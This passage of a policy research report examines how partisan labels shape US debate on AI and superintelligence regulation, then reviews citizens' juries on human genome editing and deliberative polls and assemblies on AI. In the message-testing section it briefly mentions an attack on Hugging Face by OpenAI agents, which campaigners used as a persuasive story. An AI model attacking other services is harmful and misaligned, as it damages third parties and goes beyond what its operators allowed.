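| Public health | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Global warming | +0.25 | −0.49 |
| Immigration | −0.05 | +0.16 |

Stories linking Zika to global warming widened the gap between the groups, and stories linking Zika to immigration reversed the gap. Knowing more about science didn't prevent this effect. People somewhat above average in science comprehension were 27 percentage points more likely to believe in a non-existent European outbreak when fear of Zika suited their side, compared with about 4 points for people with average scores. The stories didn't change support for measures against Zika, perhaps because nearly everyone already favoured them.

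A campaigner can likewise present superintelligence as the work of greedy billionaires, or any limit on it as a plot by bureaucrats. Either framing will alarm one group and irritate another.

### Tests on AI

No published experiment seems to have attached a real party's name to a position on superintelligence. The closest large test concerns jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

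The statements brought people's views closer together, because optimists about the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement and pessimists reacted more to the optimistic one. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues think this helps to explain why party leaders had said so little about AI, since politicians look for issues that divide voters and rouse their own side. But the invented speaker belonged to no party, and a speech by Trump or Bernie Sanders might divide people instead. Opinion on nanotechnology also didn't seem divided until someone tested how it varied with people's values.

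Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigns for AI safeguards. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) told 750 Republican voters in May 2026 that Trump was considering a plan to have the government test advanced AI before release, and 77% supported the plan. All of them saw the plan with Trump's name, so the poll can't show how much his name affected support. It may have added little, because 72% of Republicans in a different survey, reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), wanted mandatory tests before release.

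A better test is *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment scheduled for August to November 2026. Researchers prompt participants to think about a particular identity, such as their economic one, then ask them to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI.

### How far the US parties differ

American voters of both parties want much the same rules for AI, but they differ more over whom to trust and what they expect for themselves. The table's first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), based on a June 2025 survey. The next three come from the survey of 1,007 likely voters that Tech.co describes. The rows on changing opinions and careers come from a May 2026 poll in Axios (2026), and the last is a Pew result cited by The Washington Times (2026).

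| View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Developers should not build it until it is controllable | 83% | 84% |
| Safety tests before release should be mandatory | 72% | 72% |
| AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 83% | 88% |
| Own opinion of AI has improved in the past year | 44% | 35% |
| AI will harm own career opportunities and wages | 32% | 40% |
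| Trust the United States to regulate AI | 54% | 36% |

Even the five-point gap on off switches could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The 18-point gap in trust probably reflects who was president.

Politicians differ much more than voters. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and found support for AI regulation in both parties. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied, so they also examined how laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. AI was not yet associated with either party. A sponsor could present a bill as being about, say, insurance pricing, and bring in academics whom neither side distrusted. Agreement became harder once AI was tied to subjects the parties already fought over, lobbyists organised, and proposals moved from studying AI to restricting it.

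*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that local officials from the two parties disagreed less about AI's likely effects than about how government should respond. By 2023, most local Republican officials also supported regulation. But NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* reports that views in Congress now largely follow party lines, with most Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans preferring a hands-off approach.

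Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, sets out two theories of how voters could come to divide over AI. In the first, voters take their positions from party leaders, who therefore determine the politics of AI. In the second, voters sort themselves by ideology and divide along lines the leaders don't control. Recent trends fit the first theory reasonably well. Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 they no longer were. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found no partisan gap in the perceived risk of losing a job to AI through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026.

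Trump's enthusiasm could explain this, but so could age. Axios points out that younger voters lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. Political disputes over AI also don't always divide the public by party. In early 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A few months later, pollsters found a partisan gap of only one point in Anthropic's reputation.

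### Science fiction, and reasons to keep quiet

Science fiction is the oldest label for the fear of superintelligence. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In March 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the briefing room laughed.

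People who took the danger seriously had also avoided one obvious response to it. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, published an essay called "Let's think about slowing down AI". She described a field in which many people would consider building a perfectly good superintelligence to save the world but dismissed the idea of asking anyone to slow down. She collected the reasons she had heard, which included these:

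- Slowing down would hold back careful American developers and let reckless ones or China win.
- Worldwide coordination is too hard, and regulators don't understand AI.
- Researchers at AI companies are friends of the safety community, and campaigning against their work would lose their goodwill.
- Nobody could convince enough people that the danger is real.
- Slowing AI sounds like sabotage, or like hostility to technology in general.

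Only the last reason is directly about labels, although the fear of not being believed is closely related. Most of the silence came from doubts about whether a slowdown could work and from loyalty to colleagues. Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. She gave the example of human genetic modification, which countries had mostly avoided without a formal agreement. She also thought persuasion was easier than her colleagues assumed. In a survey she had led, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

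Several of these objections no longer hold. In March 2023, three months after the essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies were asking the government for the means to slow down, so campaigning for a slowdown was unlikely to alienate them. The objection about China has held up best, and Speaker Mike Johnson still uses it to argue against a moratorium.

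### "Doomers" and regulatory capture

As concern about superintelligence became respectable, its opponents turned from ridiculing the idea to questioning the people behind it. Many early advocates belonged to effective altruism, the movement whose best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his cryptocurrency company in November 2022 and was later convicted of fraud. In 2023 journalists reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, was helping to pay for AI advisers in Congress. Critics could then describe concern about AI as the project of a rich sect. The label "doomer" needs even less explanation, and it treats a claim about the probability of disaster as a personality trait of the person making it.

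Regulatory capture, a more serious charge, means that companies use regulation to protect themselves, for example by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in June 2023 that the campaign for AI regulation contained "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, and "bootleggers", who would profit from the rules. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and advised his audience to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules. That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

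A legislature can check this accusation, unlike the label "doomer". It can ask what a rule would cost a small company and exempt small companies if the cost is too high. California's 2025 safety law, for instance, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But even proof that a company was acting out of self-interest would not show that superintelligence is safe, just as a smoke alarm maker's profit from a law requiring alarms does not show that houses are safe from fire.

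Campaigners for limits also use labels. The Pro-Human AI Declaration's name implies that its opponents are against humanity. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that wants AI companies held liable for harm, published *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. The survey found that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by Andreessen. Comparing whole statements cannot separate the effect of the argument from that of its tone or author.

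### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence tried to make the labels hard to apply. Beside computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, they recruited:

- Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck
- Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser
- Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was the top US military officer under George W. Bush and Obama
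- Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore
- Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan

The Statement is hard to dismiss as the work of effective altruists because Bannon signed it, and hard to call a Republican project because Rice did. Both also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in 2026.

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the Statement, including those who had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, which required no action from them. The Statement would have stopped their main project. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told the Associated Press that he had written to them but did not expect them to sign, because each feared that a rival would overtake their company. Dean Ball, the lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that the Statement was too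 vague to turn into policy.

Some experimental evidence supports recruiting across the political spectrum. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, summarise a study in which people read arguments from invented experts with recognisable values. Readers tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When experts with each set of values appeared on both sides, readers with different values converged.

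This condition applies to both sides of the argument, so a diverse list of signatories meets only half of it. Supporters of rapid development would also need to be diverse, and to some extent they are, since they include Trump, technology investors and some Democrats. The invented experts also had no past for people to react to, whereas a Democrat who detests Bannon may trust the Statement less because he signed it. His name could repel more people than it reassures.

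Campaigners have also changed what they talk about. CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. According to its report, *AI message testing August 2026*, one story worked with all the groups. It starts with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then describes the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, and ends with future catastrophes and the need for government to act.

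Focus groups are small, and a message that participants like may do worse once opponents attack it. In Kahan's research, a description of nanotechnology designed to please both business-minded people and environmentalists failed to bring them together. Still, the two AI studies have similar findings, which explain why campaigns against superintelligence now spend so much time on chatbots and children.

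### The camps in late 2026

Republicans are split over AI regulation, largely between the White House and politicians outside it. In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues this order did much to define the two sides. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, opposed Trump's effort and proposed an AI "bill of rights", which failed. Republicans in Utah pursued an AI safety bill, which the administration told them it categorically opposed. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), Ball said most Republican voters do not accept that having no AI rules would be best.

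Republicans who want rules on AI also use partisan cues. Senator Marsha Blackburn called her proposal the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). It is harder to accuse a Republican of disloyalty for supporting a bill with that name.

Democrats mostly agree on guardrails but not on how far to go. Sanders, an independent who caucuses with Senate Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill that his party had passed in the state legislature. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill. Newsom signed a milder one a year later.

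Party discipline on AI is still weak. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September 2026 NHPR reported that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon would appear on stage together to call for curbs on AI, which would be unlikely on taxes or immigration.

### Money in elections

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light, national AI rules, and has separate arms for Democratic and Republican races. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Its advertisements attacked him over the immigration work of his former employer, the software company Palantir.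 The funders cared about the race because of AI, but the advertisements appealed to Democratic voters on immigration, an issue they already associated with party differences.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates of both parties who support AI safeguards. Opponents of regulation have much more money, but the donation gives candidates who want regulation a source of funding. It also makes it easier for opponents to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture.

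Each network funds both parties, so the money does little to make AI a partisan issue. It probably has more effect on what candidates are willing to say. A legislator who sees millions of dollars spent against Bores may decide not to mention superintelligence, and voters then won't learn her views on it.

### Stopped, delayed or changed?

Party and movement labels have not stopped the debate on superintelligence. A proposal to ban it has reached Congress, and the heads of AI companies discuss a slowdown in public. Before 2023, the fear of sounding ridiculous or hostile to technology probably delayed the debate, though Grace's list suggests that practical doubts delayed it more.

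Party and movement labels have most clearly changed the terms of the debate. People now usually discuss whether anyone should build superintelligence alongside child safety, jobs and the power of large companies. This brings in people who would not attend a talk on alignment, but it also makes their agreement harder to interpret. A mother who signs the Pro-Human AI Declaration because she is worried about chatbots may not have thought about a prohibition on superintelligence. The term "regulatory capture" also shifts attention from what a system might do to who would profit from the rules.

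The debate over superintelligence could still become partisan, as the American debate over the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine did. HPV and hepatitis B both spread through sex and can cause cancer. Health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to school requirements with little controversy, and most parents first heard of it from their child's doctor. The HPV vaccine's manufacturer campaigned for state legislatures to require it, so many people first heard of it through a partisan fight, and dozens of states rejected the requirement. Kahan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the vaccines were introduced. A prohibition on superintelligence cannot be introduced as quietly as the hepatitis B vaccine was, because only legislatures can enact one.

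## What citizens' juries on genome editing asked and found

Two citizens' juries have considered human genome editing in depth, one with 23 Australians in June 2021 and one with 21 people in Britain in September 2022. Both supported some editing under strict conditions and opposed enhancement. The weight these conclusions deserve depends on whom the organisers invited, what they asked the jurors and what they told them to assume.

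### Four days near Cambridge

The British jury met at the Wellcome Genome Campus, a centre of genetic research. Wellcome Connecting Science, which runs public engagement there, commissioned the jury. Jurors considered whether there are "any circumstances under which a UK Government should consider changing the law" to allow editing embryos for serious genetic conditions.

The organisers wanted this jury to mirror the patients of Britain's public genetics clinics, whereas most juries mirror the whole population. Genetic Alliance UK, a charity for people with genetic conditions, advertised through its networks, and 95 eligible people applied. The organisers drew names with a random number generator in several rounds to include enough men, people from ethnic minorities and people who had considered embryo testing. They chose 24, but three fell ill. Of the remaining 21, seven had a genetic condition,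 nine were parents of someone with one, and five were other close relatives. Each received £800 plus expenses.

The jurors read a handbook in advance and spent the first two days hearing witnesses. Each witness spoke for seven or eight minutes without slides. Small groups at three tables then agreed on the questions they most wanted answered, and the witnesses answered either table by table or in front of everyone. Facilitators kept the discussions going and encouraged quieter jurors to speak.

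The witnesses disagreed. The ethicist Mark Sheehan argued that people have a duty to relieve suffering and should embrace embryo editing. Jackie Leach Scully replied that society should learn to accommodate disability instead. Sarah Norcross, who runs a charity that promotes understanding of genetics and fertility treatment, asked whether editing was practical, given how rarely a cycle of IVF with embryo testing ends in a birth. Jurors also heard Christian and Islamic views, and a former government adviser explained how officials make policy.

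After each session, jurors wrote their hopes, worries and uncertainties on sticky notes, which the facilitators grouped on a wall. On the third day the jurors voted on which of 16 topics mattered most. Equity in decision-making came first with 18 votes and consent last with 4. The facilitators had planned to drop the least popular topics, but jurors pointed out that even consent mattered to nearly a fifth of them. They merged two topics and turned all 15 remaining topics into recommendations. Small groups drafted the text, the others proposed changes, and 20 jurors voted on the results online a week later.

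### Seventeen to four

The jurors voted on the main question three times. At the end of the second day, 16 said yes, two said no and three did not know. The facilitators worried that a yes-or-no vote would polarise the group, so they switched to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Position on the scale | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10: government should debate a change now, or nearly so | 5 | 13 |
| 7–8: consider a change, with strong guarantees | 11 | 4 |
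| 6: uncertain, leaning towards yes | 3 | 2 |
| 2–3: perhaps in future, but not now | 2 | 2 |
| 0–1: never, or nearly so | 0 | 0 |

The official result of 17 to 4 counts everyone who scored 8 or more as in favour, so the other four include two people who leaned towards yes. Nobody thought the government should never consider a change.

Support became much firmer on the last day, although the witnesses had finished two days earlier. Jurors had spent most of the last day writing down the guarantees they wanted, which may have made some of them more comfortable with a strong yes. If so, the vote depended on those guarantees, and a politician who quoted the 17 to 4 result without them would misrepresent the jury.

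Jurors wanted genome editing to be free on the National Health Service, with no disadvantage to families who declined it. They also wanted genome editing status to become a protected characteristic in discrimination law, like race or sex, but left open how many generations the protection should cover. The least popular recommendation, supported by 15 jurors, was to allow editing only where there is no alternative. Twenty jurors backed a framework defining which conditions qualify, partly to prevent editing for enhancement.

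### Who was missing from the room

For the *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, Curato, Parry and van Dijk assessed the jury using daily questionnaires, interviews and direct observation. They found that jurors considered the process fair and that the organisers responded quickly to most complaints. The evaluators had no part in designing the jury, but Curato disclosed that she was helping to lead a planned global assembly on the same subject.

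The three people who fell ill were all Black British and had sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia. Without them, 13 of the 21 jurors were White British, although the organisers had aimed for half. Jurors from ethnic minorities who raised unequal access to healthcare got little response at their tables. One wrote that "representation doesn't necessarily mean inclusion". The organisers then addressed the subject with the whole jury, and the jurors agreed that it should inform every recommendation.

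Some jurors also regretted the absence of people with intellectual disabilities and people who had been visibly disabled since childhood. These groups had particular reason to speak, because the jury's sharpest disagreement was between people living with a condition and parents whose children had died of one. The two witnesses who defended disabled people's interests most directly, Scully and Esther Fox, appeared only on video, and other experts answered the jurors' questions on their behalf. Sheehan could defend his case in person.

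The work was exhausting. Reported anger peaked on the third day, when jurors had to discuss what makes a condition "serious", and a few people fell asleep at their tables. Some facilitators asked for time to rest and reflect on the last day, but the organisers decided that the jury needed that time to finish the recommendations. Curato and colleagues report that the organising team itself disagreed about whether a citizens' jury suited people with so much at stake.

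In *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, Dryzek (2025) argues that random sampling does not necessarily produce a representative or transformative conversation. He recommends including people with a stake in the issue and giving extra places to marginal points of view. Patients know things that a random sample would have to learn from witnesses. But a jury made up entirely of patients and relatives leaves out people who would share the costs and social effects without expecting to benefit.

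### Perfect editing, for patients only

The organisers told jurors to assume that editing would one day make the intended change every time and no others. This let the jurors concentrate on ethics, but it also removed from consideration the danger to the child, which many people consider the main ethical objection. The vote therefore does not show how many jurors would accept a technique that went wrong in one case in a hundred. Perfect accuracy may also be impossible to confirm, because nobody can check an embryo for every unintended change without destroying it (Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2023, *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*).

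Another assumption was that the health service would offer editing only to families worried about serious inherited disease. The organisers acknowledged that this kept the discussion on disease rather than enhancement. The project's leader, Anna Middleton, told jurors on the third day that "we're not talking about enhancements". Jurors discussed enhancement anyway, asking who would draw the line between it and treatment, but none of the scheduled talks was about enhancement. Because these patients did not hear a good case on each side, their rejection of enhancement shows only what they feared editing might lead to.

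Some jurors also objected that the word "any" in the question made it hard to answer no. They were right, because someone who would consider changing the law only in 2080, and only for a single disease, would have to say yes. Even the two jurors who chose "not now" accepted, if their answer is taken literally, that suitable circumstances might arise. The evaluators therefore write that all 21 favoured considering a debate, which fits the wording of the question but obscures what those two jurors wanted.

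We also cannot infer from the vote what share of the British public would agree. Even a random sample this small would be compatible with public support anywhere from about 60% to 92%, and these jurors were volunteers from patient networks.

The jury does provide good evidence about whether patients were pressing for a change in the law, a narrower question that it was partly meant to answer. Most of these patients and relatives wanted the government to consider a change, provided that editing was safe and access to it was fair. But they disagreed about whether a world with fewer people like themselves would be better, so a politician who claimed to speak for "patients" would be ignoring some of them.

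### The Australian jury

According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the Australian organisers first interviewed 34 experts to identify the main issues, then mapped the range of opinion among ordinary people. They chose 23 jurors to reflect both the population and that range of opinion. A control group of 21 other people answered surveys without joining the jury. According to the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*, the federal government gave the project A$460,000. That is A$20,000 per juror, though the project also included interviews and surveys.

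The jurors spent four days at the Museum of Australian Democracy in Canberra, where they heard seven experts and considered under what conditions human genome editing might be acceptable. This question was much broader than the British one and included editing a living patient's cells, which does not affect descendants. It still implied that acceptable conditions might exist, so anyone opposed to all editing had to answer "none".

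*Genome Editing* (2021), a blog post that reproduces the interim report, lists the jury's twelve recommendations. The jury supported research on heritable editing, but said that if regulators ever approved such editing, it should be used only to help people have healthy, genetically related children. Members of the public would have to take part in the approval process. The jury would also permit research on embryos created for that purpose, under strict controls. Many of the recommendations had majority rather than unanimous support.

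The jury rejected enhancement more firmly for embryos than for living patients, concluding that heritable enhancement "should be prohibited" and that non-medical editing of a patient's own cells should be prohibited "for now". In public, jurors gave reasons that went beyond safety. Ena Galuega, a science fiction fan, told the health department that he feared covert enhancement of soldiers and a society divided by "designer babies".

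During the process, jurors became more interested in genome editing and more accepting of it, but they said they needed more time and more witnesses critical of the technology. Learning about genetic disease may have given them good reasons to change their minds, or the choice of witnesses may have favoured editing. Organisers could test these explanations by running two juries on the same question with different witnesses. According to the interim report, the jury had also not fully discussed the role of private companies, which is a serious gap for anyone applying its conclusions to commercial embryo selection.

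### Has any mini-public been asked about enhancement?

Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues (2022), in *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing*, recruited 30 people in South Africa through Facebook for three evenings of discussion on Zoom. Candidates had to answer every question correctly on a test of the reading material, and some took it more than 100 times. Assuming that editing was safe and effective, an overwhelming majority would allow it to prevent genetic disease or to give immunity to tuberculosis and HIV. Significant majorities opposed using it for enhancement.

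This is the most direct evidence from a mini-public, but the 30 participants all had good internet access and had passed a test, so they do not represent South Africa's population. How the results on immunity are interpreted also depends heavily on how enhancement is defined. Making a healthy embryo resistant to HIV raises it above the normal human condition, which many people would call enhancement. Thaldar and colleagues put immunity in its own category, and participants judged it much as they judged preventing disease.

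No mini-public appears to have been asked whether parents should be free to select embryos for intelligence, which is the form of enhancement now on sale. The best evidence on that question comes from surveys. The first three rows of the table come from polls that Thaldar and colleagues summarise, the fourth from the Harvard survey of US adults, and the last two from a 2023 *Science* study of more than 6,000 Americans.

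| Question | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Edit embryos to prevent an incurable, potentially fatal disease (US, AP-NORC) | 71% |
| Edit to reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life (median of 20 countries, Pew) | 60% |
| Edit to make a child more intelligent (median of 20 countries, Pew) | 14% |
| Screen embryos for traits unrelated to disease (US, Harvard) | about a third |
| Would probably select an embryo to raise a child's chance of attending a top university (US, *Science*) | 38% |
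| Would probably edit an embryo for the same purpose (US, *Science*) | 28% |

The last two rows report what people would do themselves if the service were free and safe, so they do not measure support for a law. Still, the *Science* study found embryo selection more popular than editing for the same purpose. A jury's rejection of editing for enhancement therefore does not reliably predict what it would think of embryo selection. Public opinion may also have changed since these surveys, all of which predate Nucleus's claim of a 14-point difference in IQ.

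The countries averaged in the Pew survey differed widely. In Japan, 86% called editing for intelligence a misuse of technology, while 64% of Indians supported it. A world assembly of 100 people with seats allocated by population would have about 18 Indians and one or two Japanese, so the opposition to enhancement found in Australia might not recur.

### The global assembly

*Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* contains a fairly detailed plan for a global citizens' assembly. At least 100 people from around the world, chosen by lot to reflect differences such as nationality, education, income and religion, would meet for a week or more. Where possible, they would come from national juries, so they would already know the subject. Independent bodies with no material stake in the technology would fund the assembly.

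The suggested opening question is "Should there be global principles for the regulation of genome editing technologies?" If members said yes, they would work out the principles. Otherwise, countries would go on making their own rules. The question is not directly about whether anyone should edit embryos, although members could propose a worldwide ban as one of their principles. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* itself warns that organisers can use public engagement to build support for existing policies, and urges them to let participants challenge experts' framing of the issue.

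The assembly's non-binding recommendations would go to the United Nations, the World Health Organization and national governments. The American partner, a university research centre, expected the assembly to meet in autumn 2021, after three US deliberations that spring, according to CSPO's *Public Deliberations on Human Genome Editing*. By July 2022, Participedia's *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* (2021) listed it as ongoing, with 24 to 100 participants and no recorded outcome. A later legal article, *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science*, still calls it "yet-to-be-implemented".

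As of late 2026, the assembly does not appear to have met. The organisers have not publicly explained why, though the pandemic must have made their original date difficult. Reducing the assembly to 24 members would have saved money, but a group that small could include far fewer countries.

A global assembly is clearly possible, because one on food and climate has already met. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that it chose its locations by lottery in September 2025 and presented 22 calls to action in London in June 2026. *(When) should we allow genome editing?*, a page by Involve, the charity that ran the British jury, describes that jury as feeding into the global assembly on genome editing. Without that assembly, the national juries have remained separate, with different questions and different kinds of members, so their results are hard to combine.

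### An observatory and a national conversation

The global observatory that Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed in 2018 now exists, but it does not choose a sample of citizens or ask them to vote. Its May 2025 summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended with a call for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025*. An observatory can discuss a subject for years and question assumptions that a jury has to accept to finish in four days, but it has a weaker claim to represent what ordinary people would think.

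In 2019 and 2020, a group of Dutch organisations funded by the health ministry tried to include many more people. They held more than twenty public meetings, called the DNA dialogue, where people discussed short films about imagined futures with embryo editing. The organisers reported that most participants had no absolute objection to embryo editing but would accept it only to prevent serious hereditary disease, under strict conditions. A minority considered it wrong in principle. Participants did not have to agree on recommendations, and most spent hours on the subject rather than days. Yet their conclusion closely resembles that of the Australian jury, which makes it less likely that the jury's view depended on who its 23 members happened to be.

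*Views of the Swiss public towards gene editing* reports a survey in which 47% of respondents said it was most important for a citizens' jury to hear from experts on gene editing, and 45% said the same of people living with the conditions that editing might treat. By the respondents' standard, the British organisers were right to treat patients' experience as a form of expertise, though they might have done better to call more patients as witnesses and fewer as jurors.

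### Why should anyone else accept the result?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving citizens' juries and other "mini-publics" authority over everyone else. Her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) argues that people can govern themselves only if they can see the laws they live under as supported by reasons they could accept. The members of a mini-public are chosen to resemble the population, but they then learn and change their minds, so by the end they may no longer think like the people they were meant to represent. A government that adopts their conclusion asks everyone else to defer blindly to strangers whom they did not elect and cannot remove.

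Suppose a disabled woman who was not invited to the British jury learns that 17 of its 21 members want the government to consider embryo editing. She did not hear the witnesses or take part in the discussion that moved many jurors towards a firm yes on the last day. She might have voted with the majority if she had been there, but that possibility gives her no reason to accept the result.

Supporters of mini-publics sometimes reply that citizens already trust juries in criminal trials. But a criminal jury applies a law made by elected representatives, while a jury on embryo editing helps decide what the law should be. Trust can also be misplaced, so evidence that people trust deliberating citizens more than politicians does not show that people ought to obey those citizens.

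A better reply is to treat a jury's conclusions as advice and publish its reasons. In the US state of Oregon, a citizens' panel studies a proposal before a referendum and sends voters its assessment of the best arguments on each side. Voters can ignore the assessment or use it without spending days on the subject themselves. Lafont accepts using mini-publics in this way, to help other citizens think or to challenge a majority that has not considered an issue properly. If the jury published its reasons, the woman who was not invited could read why two jurors said "not now", find out whether the majority had an answer, and take the argument up with her member of Parliament.

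## What public deliberations on AI have asked and found

Most deliberations on AI take place online, so they have usually included more people than the juries on genome editing. Many were deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988 and now runs from Stanford University. AI companies helped organise several, and the questions in these tended to be about the companies' products.

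### How a deliberative poll works

A citizens' jury ends with recommendations that its members write together. In a deliberative poll, participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, then answer the survey again. The poll compares their answers before and after, and doesn't require them to agree on a text.

A control group helps show how much of a change in opinion the deliberation caused. Suppose support for an AI law rises from 50% to 62% among participants, while a scandal in the news raises it from 50% to 55% among people who did not deliberate. The deliberation then accounts for about 7 of the 12 points.

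On Stanford's online platform, software moderates video discussions in groups of about ten. Speakers get at most 45 seconds at a time, according to democracy.community's description of a poll on Californian ballot measures. The software also prompts quiet people to speak and can intervene when someone is uncivil.

Deliberative polls can bring political opponents closer together. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used data from four large American polls, one on chatbots and the others on voting, climate, and taxes and benefits. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

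### Stanford's national poll on AI rules

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on how to regulate AI, using a Colorado law as its example. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

The law covers software that predicts something about a person and helps decide, for example, who gets a job interview or a flat. It doesn't cover chatbots. Colorado's legislature passed it in 2024 to make developers protect consumers from foreseeable risks and discrimination, but later postponed enforcement to 30 June 2026, as Government Technology reports. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and how to divide legal responsibility between the companies that develop such systems and those that use them.

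The lab's announcement lists these topics but doesn't report how opinions changed. With these sample sizes, if about half of each group supported a proposal, the difference between the two national groups afterwards would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between the two Colorado groups about 18. Tracking how each person's answers changed usually narrows these margins, but the poll could still detect only large effects in Colorado.

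An earlier deliberative poll, by Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues, asked about three government uses of AI: deciding where refugees should live, running a welfare-to-work programme, and granting parole. According to the summary on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, participants became more supportive overall after learning more about these uses. The poll had a control group, so the deliberation probably caused the change. Participants could have rejected a use outright, for instance by saying that no algorithm should influence parole.

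### Forty citizens in Switzerland

The French-speaking Swiss assembly of November 2025 met in person and let its members choose their own subjects. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days, or 2.5% of those invited. The organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery. The lottery corrected some of the bias among the volunteers, 49% of whom had a higher education, compared with 44% of all respondents and 38% of the final group.

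During the first weekend, members heard talks and sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues. During the second, they reduced these to five and wrote 20 proposals, including:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies
- a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- a label certifying that a person made a work, and a right for authors to keep AI from using theirs
- an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards
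- more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people keep meeting each other

None of the proposals deals with AI escaping human control, although 63% of questionnaire respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members came closest to the issue in their preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master", asked for limits on its power to decide by itself and wanted everyone to remain free not to use it.

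One explanation is that the assembly addressed Swiss authorities, who can fund local groups such as scout troops but cannot stop an American company from developing AI. The choice of speakers may also have mattered. The EPFL AI Center says the talks covered the history and workings of AI, the resources it needs, open models, Swiss projects, data security and regulation. Members might have chosen differently if they had heard one researcher explain how people could lose control of AI and another explain why she doubted it.

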